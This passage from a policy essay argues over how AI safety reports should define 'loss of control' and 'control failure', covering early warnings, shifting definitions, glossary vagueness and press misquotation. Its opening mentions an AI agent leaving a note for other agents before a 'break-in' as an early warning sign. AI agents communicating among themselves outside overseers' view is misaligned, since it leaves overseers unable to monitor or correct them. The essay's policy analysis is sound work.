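If the official definition of "loss of control" is narrow, people may stop looking for early warnings. Under the Safety Report's definition, nobody would have recorded the note that one of OpenAI's agents left for the others in May, two months before the break-in. Stix and colleagues add that losing control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to tell when control was lost. By the time an event clearly met the narrow definition, it might be too late to act.

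*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* nevertheless defends the narrow definition for planning responses to catastrophes. It accepts that other scenarios are concerning, but argues that catastrophic ones need different and more urgent treatment. That is sensible for an emergency plan, but an assessment has a wider purpose, so it should define both senses and include early warnings under "control failure". This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the more frightening term may still attract more money and attention. A ministry could, for example, set up an office for lasting loss of control and leave control failures to its IT staff.

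A fixed definition may also become outdated as the subject changes. Bollinger and colleagues write that the early literature treated loss of control as a threshold, with a sufficiently capable system either under human control or not. Later work added gradual drift and dependency. An assessment that had permanently adopted the earlier definition would have missed much of what researchers now call passive loss.

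But a definition only has to stay fixed within an edition. When a statistics office changes how it counts unemployment, it can publish figures using both methods for a while, so that people can tell a real rise from a change in counting. An AI assessment could do the same with its main findings. The February 2026 report could have stated whether current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control under the 2025 wording, the 2026 wording or both. This would double the work for a few sentences in each edition, which seems reasonable.

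A third objection is that an agreed definition may hide a political compromise. People who can't agree on a number can still agree on words such as "reliably" and "extremely costly". Once these words are in a glossary, readers may assume that the experts agree on what they mean. Nothing in the published texts shows that anyone chose them to settle a disagreement, and the UN doesn't review or approve its panel's findings. But vague wording can give readers that impression even if nobody intended a compromise.

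Bengio and colleagues already have a good way to deal with this. In their glossary entry for "open source model", they note that there "remains disagreement about which specific components must be available". They include no such note in their entry for a loss of control scenario, though they could easily add that contributors disagree about how costly "extremely costly" is. Some compromises would remain even with such a note. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel chose a case about AI agents for its first brief and then examined it as a question of control, leaving out who built the system and what incentives they had. A glossary can't show that a different choice of case would have led to a different discussion.

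The most practical objection is that people who quote an assessment will ignore its definitions. The UN panel wrote that the traditional model of safeguarding was unravelling, but The News International reported in its headline that "AI safety" was unravelling. An assessment's own writers can forget its definitions too. The UN panel included a disclaimer about humanlike minds, but Tucker and colleagues quote a passage from its brief in which agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group.

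This objection is strong against relying on a glossary but weaker against using separate names. A journalist who copies "control failure" from a press release keeps the broad sense without having to look it up, while "loss of control" could be read in either sense. Some journalists will still substitute a more exciting name. The panel could then point to its own wording and ask for a correction, which is difficult while its documents use one term for both senses.
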